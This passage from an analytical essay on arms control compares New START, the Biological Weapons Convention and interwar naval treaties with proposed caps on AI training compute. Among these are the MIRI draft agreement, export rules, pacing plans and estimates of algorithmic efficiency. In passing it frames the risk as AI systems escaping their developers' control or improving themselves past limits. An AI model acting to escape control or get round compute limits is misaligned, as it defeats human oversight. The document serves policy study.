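In September 2025, Russia offered to keep to the limits for one more year. The United States didn't respond, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argued that renewal would have bound only the United States, because Russia had stopped implementing the treaty. The State Department had found that Russia stayed close to the numerical limits, which weakens this argument, but without inspections the United States had less assurance that Russia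 would continue to do so. The US government also objected that the treaty left out China. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's head of arms control, called a treaty with "only one nuclear power" inappropriate, RFE/RL reported.

### After the treaty expired

Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of a handshake deal that neither the United States nor Russia would do anything drastic for six months. Russia's foreign minister then said Moscow would observe New START's limits as long as it saw Washington doing the same (Isachenkov, 2026, *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*). After the six months, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the two governments were not in dialogue.

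The United States and Russia could both deploy more warheads without building any new missiles. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could add up to 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 400 to 500 to its submarines, a realistic figure below the theoretical maximum. Russia could add about 400 on land and 200 to 300 at sea. The United States could add weapons most quickly to its bombers, which have up to 800 available, many stored at the bomber bases. If both countries loaded everything they could, their deployed arsenals would nearly double, though the Federation considers that very unlikely.

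Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, told a Senate committee that Russia could expand its arsenal faster than the United States if Washington ignored its offer, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that France, Britain and the United States have all decided to enlarge their arsenals, partly because of concern about Russia.

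The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* cites a 2025 estimate of about 1,718 deployed Russian warheads. That doesn't prove Russia broke the treaty limit of 1,550, because the estimate includes weapons stored at bomber bases, while the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead.

On 19 November 2026, the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement contained no steps towards limits, and Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable. China has just over 600 warheads, so a freeze would leave it far behind Russia and the United States, much as the 1922 ratio left Japan behind. Donald Trump said that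 when he asked China to stop building, the Chinese asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons. But Xi Jinping's statement left out China's usual condition that Russia and the United States must make deep cuts before China will negotiate.

*The 700 Club* (Lewis, 2026) proposes that the United States, Russia and China each pledge to deploy no more than 700 long-range missiles and bombers. All three are already below that number, and they can use satellites to check each other's compliance. However, the pledge would leave China free to put more warheads on each missile, as the United States and the Soviet Union did after SALT I. Lewis accepts this weakness because he wants the pledge to give the countries time to negotiate.

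### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, a few weeks before SALT I. It banned countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. A government that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly expanded its programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially did civilian work, such as making vaccines. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned how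 large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one institute, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted the violation in 1992.

The violator developed the weapon without competition from the states that obeyed the ban. Its military advantage may have been smaller than the size of its programme suggests. American leaders had given up biological weapons partly because they thought these added little to nuclear ones. A nuclear-armed country could still deter an attack, but the same violation would have been more dangerous for a country with no nuclear weapons or powerful allies.

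The Soviet motive is also less clear than it looks. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had believed the Americans had a secret programme too. Inspections of both countries might have persuaded the Soviet leaders to stop if they shared this belief. But if they knew the Americans had stopped, and kept going to gain an advantage, inspections could only have exposed the Soviet programme.

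### Showing enough, but not too much

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman point out that a state can always prove it isn't arming by letting its rivals look, so they think fear of cheating alone can't explain why arms control is so rare. But inspectors who can confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that its rival would do better to use the information against it.

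Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. Arming costs k, and an attempt succeeds within one period with probability λ. If it hasn't succeeded, the watching state detects it with probability τ. Let G be what success would be worth to the arming state, compared with being caught. Let S be the value the deal creates by avoiding the costs of arming and conflict, which the watching state can use to reward compliance. If periods are short enough to ignore discounting, a deal that relies on spies and satellites alone can hold when

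[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat, and the left side is the reward the cheat would lose, multiplied by the chance that the cheating becomes known, either because it succeeds or the other side detects it.

Suppose S is 10, G is 30, k is 1, and arming has a 20 per cent chance of success in each period. The temptation is then 5, and the deal can hold if the other side detects at least 37.5 per cent of attempts that are still under way. If a new technology raises the chance of success to 30 per cent, the temptation rises to 8 and the required detection rate to 71 per cent. A ban on all nuclear weapons likewise needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a few secret weapons matter more when the rival has none.

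When satellites aren't good enough, the arming state can admit inspectors. Suppose the deal is worth 100 to the two states together, and the arming state could get 45 by shutting the inspectors out and starting to arm. It needs at least 45 to stay in the deal, which leaves at most 55 for its rival. If what the inspectors learn would make an attack worth 60 to the rival, no division of the 100 can satisfy both.

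If inspections that detect 71 per cent of cheating keep the value of an attack below 55, a deal is possible. If the value of an attack passes 55 at a detection rate of 65 per cent, any inspections strict enough to prevent cheating are too revealing to be safe. (In the full model, that extra knowledge also changes the temptation to cheat.)

Without this trade-off, a deal is possible in the model however great the temptation is, because perfect monitoring would leave nothing to gain from cheating. Coe and Vaynman conclude that neither side would then need to trust the other or share its aims. But their argument assumes that arming and conflict are costly, so a deal always saves something. It covers a hostile state that wants power at the lowest possible cost, but not one that enjoys the build-up itself, as Carlsmith's locusts would.

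### Iraq, the 1930s and the Cold War

One of the three sets of negotiations used to test the theory began after the Gulf War of 1991, when the United States demanded proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended these programmes by 1996, but continued to obstruct inspectors. The most contested sites included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the agency that both hid the weapons programmes and protected him. He had reason to fear inspections, because the CIA had placed people on earlier inspection teams while trying to have him overthrown. American officials took his refusals as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

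In the model, both sides know how dangerous inspections would be. But Coe and Vaynman say American leaders were largely unaware of how much the inspections threatened Saddam. The war therefore resulted partly from a misunderstanding that their model leaves out, though Iraq's reasons for refusing inspections fit the theory well.

Between the world wars, governments agreed on limits for large warships but not for armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in open yards, and the British Admiralty thought spies and other sources would soon report a new one. Civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to making bombers, so limits on air forces would have required inspectors. Britain refused to accept them, partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low and it did not want France to find out. These British records are strong evidence for the theory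 because they show officials privately weighing the need for inspections against the risk of exposing military weakness.

During the Cold War, the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but succeeded with SALT I in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites. The missiles had also become easier to identify. In the early 1960s, military missiles and space rockets stood on similar launch pads, but by the end of the decade many missiles were in silos.

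The INF Treaty of 1987 banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. These missiles were small and moved on vehicles, so satellites alone couldn't verify the ban. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, but dropped the idea when its officials realised that Soviet inspectors could then visit secret American factories. The two sides settled on narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

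Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes the cases important, but the trade-off did not necessarily cause all of that spending. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks in each country can block agreements mainly because neither side will accept monitoring strict enough to satisfy the other's hawks.

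The Biological Weapons Convention fits the theory less well. Western intelligence could not reliably detect a secret programme, so the theory predicts that no deal would hold, yet governments signed one. The convention was never a working deal in the model's terms, because one party was arming all along, but the theory does not explain why the others signed.

### Weapons that look like civilian equipment

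Limits are harder to check when civilians use the same technology, mainly for two reasons. A rival needs closer monitoring to tell military and civilian versions apart if they look alike. And if the technology is widely used, inspectors looking for violations will also see many other secrets.

| | The technology has few uses | The technology has many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian versions are easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles in silos: limits that satellites can check | Large warships: limits without inspections |
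| Military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart | Nuclear fuel plants: countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections | Satellites, drones and cyber weapons: hardly any limits |

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside to check. Countries have accepted these inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 because a visit to a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of their forces. In the 1960s, West Germany worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but it also saw a benefit in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

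Satellites moved from the group that was easiest to limit to the one that was hardest. In the 1960s they had only a few uses, and American intelligence could usually tell what each Soviet satellite was for. By the 1980s, armies and businesses relied on them for many purposes, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also disable it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Americans refused repeated Soviet requests to include the Space Shuttle in a ban, and they were unwilling to let inspectors examine American satellites closely.

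Biotechnology is also in the hardest group because the same equipment can grow vaccines or weapons. AI chips raise a similar problem because they can run both civilian and military programs. But these two features alone don't determine the outcome. Japan left the treaty even though its battleships were easy to recognise and count.

### Did the caps achieve anything?

The Washington and London treaties held back spending on large warships for more than a decade. Navies spent some of the savings on cruisers, but not all, because a 10,000-ton cruiser cost much less than a battleship. Substitution did much more harm after SALT I, when both sides put more warheads on the same launchers and each had more to fear from a first strike. The limits on launchers still helped military planners, who knew how many missiles the other side could have and did not have to prepare for thousands more.

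New START assured the United States and Russia that neither would exceed its limits on warheads, and both designed their new missiles, submarines and bombers on that assumption. Without data or inspections, planners are more likely to prepare for the worst, and the other side may then see those preparations as a threat. The treaty was therefore valuable for more than the weapons it removed.

Sceptics doubt that the caps caused much of this restraint. The strategist Colin Gray argued in his 1992 book *House of Cards* that arms control is possible only between states that hardly need it, because serious rivals won't accept limits that matter. In 1996, the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued more generally that states mostly obey treaties because the treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. New START gives this view some support.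 The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* explains that the United States and Russia could accept the caps because each already had enough weapons to threaten the other. In November 2026, nine months after the treaty expired, both were still below its limit of 700 missiles and bombers.

Another possible explanation for that restraint is that each country was still holding back because of the other, since Russia had promised to observe the limits if the United States did. New missiles also take years to build, so the number of warheads, which both countries could raise within months, is a better test. But outsiders can no longer count the warheads on site.

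Some agreements also required states to give up weapons they had or were building. In 1922, navies scrapped ships that were still under construction. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and both admitted inspectors to confirm it. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, saying that Russia had built a banned missile. A limit that requires no cuts when states sign it may also restrict them later. If China kept expanding under Lewis's proposed pledge, it would eventually have to either stop at 700 missiles and bombers or openly break its promise.

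## What limits on AI computing power have been proposed or tried?

If an AI company cuts corners to be first with a system powerful enough to escape its control, everyone may suffer, whereas a navy that cut corners to launch a battleship first mostly endangered its own sailors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled an AI race of this kind.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, the team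 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anybody is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e to it. But with n teams it would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. It stops cutting when the gain, εse/µ, equals the loss, ε/n. This happens at

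s = µ / (e × n)

If the result is 1 or more, the teams take every precaution.

Suppose µ is 2, so that a team that drops all precautions gains an advantage equal to half the largest possible gap in capability between teams. With five teams and an enmity of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the race ends in disaster 60 per cent of the time. Each team still has a 20 per cent chance of winning, the same as if all five took full precautions, but its chance of winning without a disaster falls from 20 per cent to 8. Every team would therefore gain from an agreement to take full precautions.

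The table shows the chance of disaster when µ is 2.

| Whose capabilities each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking risks. Information also adds to the danger, because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind takes fewer precautions to stay ahead. If the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 1, its safety level falls to 0.3.

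Extra teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters far more than haste. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats many others. If µ, the importance of capability relative to haste, is 10 and enmity is 1, going from two teams to five lowers the risk of disaster from 1.3 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams could merge, build trust or agree on common aims. Their model doesn't include computing power, but it implies that sharing computing power equally could be dangerous. If five hostile teams all had the same computers, their capabilities would probably be more alike. If that lowered µ from 2 to 1, the risk when nobody knows anyone's capability would rise from 60 to 80 per cent, because skimping on safety would more often decide the winner. A rule that evens up the teams could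 therefore do harm unless it also keeps all of them from building the dangerous system too soon.

### Why chips are the usual target

Most of the proposed limits apply to compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI systems. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case for this approach. Compute is easier to control than research ideas, which anyone can copy at almost no cost. Officials can count chips, and every developer has to get them from a seller, who can refuse. Only a few companies make them. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train leading models, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells the machines that print their finest circuits.

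The case has become more complicated since 2024 because developers now also improve results by letting a model compute for longer while it answers a question, which a limit on training does not cover. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes disagreement over whether a threshold should count only a model's initial training or also later refinement and use. Some of the researchers it reviews would combine compute with other measures, because the link between a model's compute and its abilities is a pattern in past results, not a scientific law.

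Withholding chips has also proved difficult. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China through the company Megaspeed, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Huang said he had been unaware of any diversion.

### Thresholds that limit nothing

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, or arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The threshold determines which developers face this extra oversight, but it doesn't cap computing power, so they may still train a model a hundred times larger.

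In October 2023, a United States executive order set a higher threshold, requiring developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold to decide which developers must publish safety plans and report incidents.

### Limits on training

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a ban on developing AI systems using more than an agreed amount of computing power, with an international agency to enforce it.

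The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt progress towards AI far more capable than people, has published a more detailed draft. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, while smaller ones would need neither. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or their equivalent, outside a monitored site.

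The ban would apply to new models trained with less computing power than some that people already use. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the limit, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they think a threshold set too high would do enormous harm. Under Weitzman's analysis, a quantity limit works better than a price in this situation. The draft limits each training run but not the total, so total training could still grow through many smaller runs if the authorities approved them.

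The United States and China would lead the agreement and form its first executive council. Members would also restrict research into better training methods, because otherwise models could keep improving on the permitted amount of compute. The halt might last for decades, until researchers had a track record of making AI do what people intend and other conditions were met.

The proposers argue against waiting until the danger is clearer, because a government can stop a dangerous system most easily before anyone has trained it. Afterwards, it would also have to control everyone who might run the system. The proposers admit that there is no political will for their agreement yet, so they suggest reaching it in stages, beginning with transparency.

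### Shares for countries and researchers

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued an export rule that divided the world into three groups. Eighteen allies could buy American AI chips without a national limit. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most other countries would each be limited to the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips in total from 2025 to 2027.

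Large cloud companies could apply to build data centres beyond a country's allocation. They had to keep at least 75 per cent of their AI compute in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one other country. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips a year for one buyer did not count towards the national total. A large order could therefore have been split among several buyers to avoid the limit, and 30 separate buyers could have imported about 51,000 chips between them.

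The rule was meant to keep the United States and its allies ahead, not to end a race. Like the naval ratio of 1922, it gave some countries a reason to try to escape its limits. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, two days before most of its requirements would have taken effect, so the allocations were never really tested. The administration said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries. Separate American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which began in 2022, stayed in place after the rule was withdrawn, though the government has repeatedly changed which chips they cover.

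Governments can also reserve compute for people who cannot outbid the large companies. Britain's Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips, opened fully in July 2025, and researchers can apply to use it. In January 2024, the United States began a pilot programme that gives researchers access to computers run by agencies and companies. These programmes resemble the fishing quota that Alaska reserves for coastal villages, but they take nothing away from the largest users.

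These rules count different things, so the table compares them by showing how long each group of chips would take to reach three of the thresholds if it worked on a single model. The times are based on the assumption that every chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, roughly half an H100's top speed in low-precision arithmetic.

| Chips | 10^22 FLOP (approval needed in the draft agreement) | 10^24 FLOP (ban in the draft agreement) | 10^25 FLOP (EU threshold) |
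|---|---|---|---|
| 16, the most allowed outside monitored sites | 7 days | 2 years | 20 years |
| 5,448, Isambard-AI | 31 minutes | 2 days | 3 weeks |
| 50,000, a country's allocation in the 2025 export rule | 3 minutes | 6 hours | 2 days |

The country allocations would have limited how many large models a country could train or run, but would have done little to stop it from training a single one.

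### The turn to pacing in 2026

In 2023 OpenAI called for the US government to license powerful models. The federal government later turned against regulation and opposed the states' attempts at it, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to "pace" automated AI development.

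Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, use "pacing" to mean controlling when AI systems above a given capability level arrive. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained that nobody knows how to implement it and warned that policymakers may adopt a flawed version if nobody works out a better one.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), published the same day as that criticism, proposed a specific plan. Each company would log every job on its chips and classify it by whether it helps to make AI more capable. An independent auditor would check the results before the company published them. The company would then have to keep work on new capabilities below a fixed share of its compute.

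In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64 per cent of its compute to develop new capabilities, 19 per cent to serve customers and 4 per cent for other research, such as safety. A cap of 15 per cent would cut its capabilities work by about three-quarters. They roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up their own development, by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent disaster, and would use it to arrange something more lasting.

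The cap would require the deepest cuts from the company using the largest share of its chips for capabilities work. If two companies have 100,000 chips each, and one uses 64 per cent of them for capabilities and the other 30 per cent, both would have to come down to 15,000 chips. But a company that bought another 100,000 chips could use 30,000. A percentage cap therefore leaves companies with a reason to keep buying chips and does not limit how many they have in total. Its effect also depends on what counts as capabilities work, which the proposers admit is hard to separate from everything else.

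Congress is considering a more open-ended power. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026 and a draft text on 2 December. The draft would let CAISI, a Commerce Department body, require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". Inputs could include compute. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research. They call the bill the strongest of three before Congress, all of which would let the government block dangerous models.

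| Bill | Who would test the models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, with possible limits on growth |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE draft's emergency power to halt a model would apply almost at once, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Larsen and Dean's cap, if it started in January 2027 and worked as they hope, would have produced its year of delay before those measures took effect. Maloy is the only Republican backing any of the three bills. In a statement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, the sponsors said that states could adopt stronger protections.

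A few days later, on 7 December, California legislators introduced a package of bills that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, as KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports. One of the bills, SB 27, would limit the share of compute that leading companies may use for AI research and development. It would also set minimum spending on safety and security, and make companies wait before using a new model for AI research. The government could also limit the speed or level of capabilities and adjust those limits over time. Another bill, AB 1, would lower the compute threshold in California's existing law to 10^25 FLOP.

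The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes both bills in *RTFB* (2026). He supports SB 27, but says he would not have endorsed a bill like it a year earlier, for fear that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks AI systems could begin improving themselves in less than a year.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the White House's system for AI models as de facto licensing. The administration had not published the rules by October, so outsiders could not tell which models they covered.

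International agreement is further behind. In the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, governments and companies promised to work on common methods for testing models and to share information about incidents. Developers also promised to have ways of shutting down their models, including during training. The text sets no common limit on compute or capabilities. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, but not the United States or China. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, said the declaration lacks teeth.

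### Lost benefits

Any limit that delays dangerous systems may also delay useful ones. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, supports pacing, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he expects AI to bring enormous gains in medicine, science and the reduction of poverty. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up some benefits and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They argue that people could keep using existing models and developers could keep building specialised systems such as self-driving cars. They also argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify the loss. Someone who accepts that reasoning but puts the chance at one in ten thousand could still reject the agreement.

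A cap on the percentage of a company's compute used for capabilities work would hurt the public less in the short run, because the company could use the freed chips to serve customers. In an illustration by Larsen and Dean, cutting capabilities work from 64 to 19 per cent of compute raises the share serving customers from 19 to 51 per cent. More people could then use today's models, but better models would take longer to arrive.

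### An advantage to those outside

A limit in one country may let another take the lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, the next country might need a couple of years. They therefore want a worldwide agreement, with export controls and sanctions against those who stay out and, if necessary, further steps to disrupt their projects.

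Lifland and colleagues argue that an American slowdown would also slow China. Chinese companies train models on the output of American ones, and may steal American methods, so a slowdown would leave them less to learn from. Suppose China is six months behind and a new law halves the speed of American progress. China would catch up in a year at full speed, but would need two years if weaker American models slowed it to three-quarters of its former speed. This argument makes a temporary slowdown look safer, but China would still catch up unless it slowed down as much as the United States or joined an agreement.

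### Protection for the largest companies

In October 2026, the investor David Sacks objected to a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress, arguing that large companies can afford paperwork that would ruin a small one. The bill would have classed models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems, and Sacks said it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

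The arithmetic supports his point about the number. A chip that does 10^15 useful operations a second would take about 2.8 million hours to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP. At a rent of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $5.6 million, which a well-funded start-up could pay. But lawmakers can add a second test, as California's SB 53 does by reserving its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

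Others thought the same draft asked too little of large companies. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft served Anthropic's business interests and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. A company can benefit from a weak law that replaces a stronger one, even if the weak law places no burden on start-ups.

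Mowshowitz replies that the California bills' meaningful restrictions apply only to the leading developers, so they would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. That is a good answer for a rule that slows the leaders and leaves smaller rivals free to catch up, but not for a ban on all large training runs. Under the draft agreement, companies could keep offering models they had trained above 10^24 FLOP before the ban, but a newcomer could not train a model on the same scale. The existing companies would keep the advantage of moving early, like the boat owners who received the first fishing quotas because of their past catches.

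## Would a limit on computing power keep its force, and could it be checked?

A fixed limit on training compute loosens over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months. After four years, or six halvings, a developer needs only a sixty-fourth as much. A limit of 10^25 FLOP then allows an ability that would have taken about 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP at the start.

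A halving time of eight months is close to the measured one. Ho and colleagues (2024) compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the 95 per cent confidence interval as 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over four years, the limit would loosen about 10-fold at the slow end of that range and about 1,600-fold at the fast end.

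### How fast the limit loosens

Several newer estimates are higher. One comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which drafted the agreement with the 10^24 limit. Its analysis, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, it identifies the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, then fits a line to estimate how fast the compute required fell. The median rate of decline was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the author's own judgement was about 60-fold.

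The other common method fits one formula to a whole set of models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) used 809 models to separate the effect of compute from the effects of release date and developer. It found that methods shared across the field improved 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, a little over threefold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of two- to sixfold a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reviews estimates from 1.1-fold to 300-fold in *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Its best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

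| Yearly fall in the compute needed | What a limit of 10^25 FLOP allows after four years, in first-year terms | Time until an ability that takes 100 times the limit fits under it |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 1.6 × 10^26 | 6.6 years |
| 2.8-fold (halving every eight months) | 6.4 × 10^26 | 4.4 years |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 10^29 | 2 years |
| 16-fold (MIRI's median) | 6.6 × 10^29 | 1.7 years |
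| 60-fold (MIRI's weighted average) | 1.3 × 10^32 | 1.1 years |

The last two rows stretch a short run of data over four years, so their middle column is especially doubtful.

Part of the disagreement comes from sparse data. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and tests soon become too easy for the models, so a trend line may depend on only a few models. Epoch AI mentions one such line that implied a 30,000-fold fall in a year. Some formulas assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could make one estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high. Estimates also differ because some leave out the later stages of training, and much of the apparent progress in methods may really be progress in training data.

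Many improvements also help large runs more than small ones, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which compared small models trained with and without the main innovations of the past decade. The biggest gain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, on which today's language models are based. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest standard of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a stricter one. The paper puts the total gain for small runs at less than 100-fold between 2012 and 2023, whereas Ho and colleagues had estimated 22,000-fold. The experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP, so the result may not hold for runs a million times larger.

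In one model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), better methods raise ability only while developers have enough compute to exploit them, so ability eventually stalls once compute stops growing. If that model applies, a compute limit would slow the progress that would otherwise weaken the limit. But the paper adds that researchers on a fixed compute budget might get better at using small runs, as academic laboratories do to some extent now.

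Mertens and colleagues found that compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of the performance of the best models. But the compute that the main developers needed to reach a modest test score fell 50-fold in about two years. A limit is therefore likely to work better at preventing new abilities than at stopping developers from matching existing ones.

### Lowering the limit, restricting research or buying time

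A government could lower the limit as methods improve, but if it can't tell how fast they are improving, it will lower the limit too little or too much. If the compute needed halves every eight months, a limit of 10^25 FLOP would have to drop to about 1.6 × 10^23 within four years to keep the same abilities out of reach. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, the limit would have to drop to 10^21, a level at which the draft agreement doesn't require approval.

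Smaller runs also need fewer chips, so inspectors have more places to watch. After six halvings, an ability that once took 1,024 chips to train would take 16, the most the draft lets anyone keep outside a monitored site. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects compute limits to become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card is ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

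A second option is to restrict the research that makes training cheaper. Barnett, who works at MIRI, thinks a halt of more than a few months would probably need some such restrictions. Inspectors could track leading researchers and interview them regularly, which is feasible while relatively few people can advance the best models. But researchers could move to a country that refuses to take part, and governments may not open their classified programmes to foreign inspectors. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds that restrictions on research would probably fail without limits on compute, because developers could still get more out of known methods by running them on more chips.

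Interviews with people would matter less if AI systems did the research. Tadepalli modelled this case with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. Progress kept accelerating in 49 per cent of the simulations, though Tadepalli warns that this figure is not a probability. The largest source of uncertainty was the rate of efficiency gains. The model leaves out any shortage of compute for training and experiments. A training limit would create that shortage, so the result probably overstates how easily AI systems doing research could get around the limit.

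Finally, a government could accept that a limit only buys time. If an ability takes R times the permitted compute, and the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, the delay in years is

log R / log r

A limit ten times stricter lasts 2.2 years longer if the computing requirement halves every eight months, but only one year longer at Epoch AI's best guess of the halving rate. Whether the extra time justifies the stricter limit depends on what people can do with that time.

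### What a training limit does not count

Developers can also get better results by letting a finished model compute for longer. Barnett points out that if dangerous results required a lot of this extra computing, only large clusters could produce them, and the agreement would already cover those.

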